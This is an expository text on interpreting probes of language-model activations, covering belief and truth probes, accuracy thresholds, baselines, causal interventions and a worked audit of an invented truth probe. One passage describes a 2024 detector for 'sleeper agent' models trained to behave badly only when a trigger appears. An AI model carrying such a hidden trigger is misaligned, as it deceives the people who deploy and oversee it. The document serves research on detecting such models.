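Accuracy alone can't show that a probe has identified a belief, because the probe has to be tested on statements whose truth is already settled. Among such statements, the true ones are also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners, so a probe that tracked either of those properties would be just as accurate. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences. Coherence in the probe's outputs isn't enough either, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

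It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of belief than one of grammar, because an informative model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking at tasks that depend on a belief. Suppose a model has to recommend the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If pushing its marker for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false" makes it recommend the $75 one as cheaper, that is evidence that the model uses the marker.

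They consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant, because anything that can mark a statement as true can mark the wrong statement as true. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also omits the criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Even if misrepresentation doesn't belong in the definition, Harding's test for it is useful because it examines the inputs on which the network fails.

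### When the model is mistaken

Suppose a model classifies 500 statements as true or false and gets 50 wrong, for instance by classifying "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. Probe A matches the correct labels on all 500 statements. Probe B matches the model's answer every time, including the 50 errors, so its accuracy is 90%.

On Harding's account, B is the better candidate for what the model relies on. In its 50 errors, B may be correctly reading the model's representation of a statement, and that representation may be wrong. To test this, the researcher changes the activation for each of those statements until B gives the true label, then checks whether the model's answer improves.

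Probe A already gives the true label for these 50 statements, so there is nothing to correct. If the model based its answers on A's direction alone, it should have answered them correctly, so whatever A reads can't explain the model's errors. A's perfect score is therefore evidence against the claim that A reads what the model uses, although it remains good evidence that truth is decodable.

One defense of A is that the model might represent the truth but output something else, perhaps because it repeats popular misconceptions. The researcher can test this with tasks that depend on the fact, such as planning a visit to Australia's parliament. If the plan sends the visitor to Canberra, the model has the right information somewhere, and A may be reading it. If the plan sends the visitor to Sydney, the model is more likely to be wrong about the fact.

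Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion seems to favour A, but they apply it only where we can expect true beliefs. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with statements about whether it is raining rather than about monetary policy. If we leave out the 50 misconceptions, A and B are equally accurate. Coherence doesn't separate them either, though it does separate B from a probe that makes errors at random. If B reads a mistake the network really makes, it should also mark "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as true and "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" as false. The choice between A and B then depends on which representation the network uses.

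Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of true, which would be fairer to models trained on misleading data. They decided against it because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after training on much of the internet. They allow that this standard may suit models trained on curated data.

In the same example, if the training set includes statements the model is mistaken about, and labels them by whether they are actually true, fitting the probe favours A over B. A researcher who wants to find the model's beliefs should leave those statements out of training and use them afterwards as a test.

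### How much accuracy is enough?

One view is that a claim about representation needs a highly accurate probe. If a network gets a property from a single direction, its output can't be more accurate than the best possible reading of that direction. BERT chose the right verb form in 98.6% of Canby and colleagues' sentences, so it can't be relying only on a direction that gives the subject's number correctly 65% of the time.

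A high minimum also excludes weak signals, which are common. Aamir and Bin Adil used a direction to predict whether a model gives in to an objection. It beat its shuffled-label threshold in seven of eight models, but reached their minimum AUC of 0.70 in only three. Without the minimum, they would have had seven positive findings. The same procedure perfectly distinguished prompts with an objection from prompts without one in all eight models, so it could find a direction when the signal was strong.

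Setting the minimum in advance stops researchers from moving it later, but it doesn't justify choosing 0.70. Accuracy also depends on things other than the representation, such as the number of training examples. A minimum can select the wrong direction, too. In "Pretty Linear Liars", the DAS direction decoded birth year much less accurately than the least-squares direction but had a far larger effect on the output.

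Others ask only that a probe score reliably above the right baseline. Hebart and Baker take this view for brain research. This avoids mistaking a noisy measurement for a missing representation. But with enough test data, almost any difference is reliable. An accuracy of 52% on 10,000 balanced examples is four standard errors above chance, but it would explain very little about the network's behaviour.

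Choosing the baseline is also difficult. When Aamir and Bin Adil tested individual attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, 57.1% of first-layer heads beat their shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25.0% of heads in the middle third of the layers. Yet first-layer heads have mixed information between tokens only once, so they can hardly encode whether the model is about to give in. Aamir and Bin Adil attribute part of this result to prompt wording, because the episodes they compared contained different kinds of objection. Shuffling the labels also breaks their link with the wording, so a shuffled-label baseline can't detect this problem.

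A third view is that causal tests should be decisive. If the purpose of a representation is to explain behaviour, the test is whether changing it changes the behaviour, and a direction with modest accuracy may be better for changing behaviour than one with high accuracy. But causal tests also need accurate probes. Harding's tests use probes to check whether an intervention changed the intended property and left the others alone. If those probes are poor, an unchanged output could mean that the network doesn't use the property or that the intervention missed it.

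Harding points out a further limitation of interchange interventions. They show what the network would do if it represented one input as it represented another, which is the same as representing the first input correctly only if the network represented the second correctly.

The required accuracy should depend on the claim. To show that a property is decodable, a probe only has to beat a well-chosen baseline reliably. If the claim is that the network relies on a direction, the probe's accuracy should be compared with the network's own accuracy on the task. If the probe is much less accurate, that suggests the network has another source for the property, which an intervention can test.

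### Probes as sources of hypotheses

The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets six standards for probing studies:

1. Report control-task baselines.
2. Use the simplest probe that will do, and justify any extra complexity.
3. Test whether the property has a causal role, for example by amnesic probing or activation patching (copying activations between inputs).
4. Show the trend over layers as well as the best layer.
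5. Distinguish the claim that a network encodes a property from the claim that the property affects its output.
6. Report how stable the findings are across random seeds and data splits.

Researchers could meet all six of these sensible requirements and still misinterpret their probe. None requires checking whether the weight vector is a filter or a pattern. Checking stability across data splits wouldn't have revealed how much Noël's directions depended on the wording of the prompts. The survey's broader framework for interpretability claims includes robustness to paraphrase, and probing studies should test for it too.

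The survey recommends using probes mainly to generate hypotheses about which properties a network encodes and uses, then testing those hypotheses by steering or patching. It doesn't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour.

For some purposes, however, it is enough to show that a probe can decode the information. Suppose a hospital wants to share a network's activations without revealing patients' diagnoses. If a probe can recover the diagnoses, the activations aren't safe to share, whether or not the network uses that information. The survey accepts probes for such audits. Sharkey and colleagues also accept that correlation may be enough if it holds on the data where the probe will be used, and they recommend testing it on data that differ from the training set.

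The survey's example is a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears in the prompt. They calculated the detector's direction as the difference between mean activations for pairs of prompts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" and with "no". The detector identified triggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99, even though the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

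The detector works very well, but its success is only weak evidence that its direction represents danger. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that triggered and ordinary prompts produce such different activations that many directions would separate them.

### An audit of an invented probe

Suppose a researcher trains a logistic probe on a layer with 4,096 features to distinguish true statements from false ones. The 2,000 statements are split equally among true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated. The probe trains on 1,600 of them and correctly classifies 376 of the other 400, or 94%. No subject appears in both sets.

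| Claim | Test needed | Result that would defeat the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth is decodable from this layer | Compare held-out accuracy with that of probes trained on shuffled labels | The shuffled-label probes often score as high |
| The model encodes truth along w | Compare w with the average change in activation between matched true and false statements, for several topics and for negated statements | w is far from the direction of that change, or the direction differs greatly between kinds of statement |
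| The model uses w to judge truth | Swap the component along w between true and false statements, and do the same with random directions | Swaps along w change no more answers than swaps along random directions |

The 95% interval for the accuracy runs from about 91% to 96%. Training accuracy is uninformative because there are fewer training examples than features. If none of 100 probes trained on shuffled labels scores above 58%, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, which supports the claim that truth is decodable. A classifier given only the words scores 61%, so truth is much easier to decode from the layer than from the wording. If that classifier had also reached 94%, truth would still be decodable, but the layer might have added nothing.

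Suppose w has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the average change in activation (an angle of 76 degrees). This refutes the claim that the model encodes truth along w. The average change is a better candidate. If it points in nearly the same direction for affirmative and negated statements and for every topic, the researcher can claim that the model encodes truth along that direction instead. If it reverses for negated statements, it probably tracks whether the words belong together.

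To test whether the model uses either direction, the researcher asks it whether each of the 400 statements is true, and it answers 380 correctly. On those 380, swaps along w change 2% of the answers, the same as swaps along random directions, so the researcher has to reject the claim that the model uses w. Swaps along the average change affect 45% of the answers, which supports the claim that the model uses that direction, provided that the answers switch between "true" and "false" and don't turn into nonsense.

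If the probe's 24 errors were unrelated to the model's 20 wrong answers, we would expect the two sets to share about one statement. If they share 15 instead, the probe agrees with the model on 96.5% of the statements, more often than it agrees with the labels. The researcher should first check those 15 labels, because a wrong label would also make the probe and the model both appear wrong when they are right.

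If the labels are right, the model may be misrepresenting these statements. To test this, the researcher can shift each activation along the average change, towards the correct answer. Suppose this corrects 11 of the 15 answers, while random shifts of the same length correct one. The comparison is essential because there are only two possible answers, so a shift that made the answers random would correct about half. If the shift towards the correct answer had corrected none, the mistakes would more likely have come from another part of the network, even though the probe had predicted most of them.
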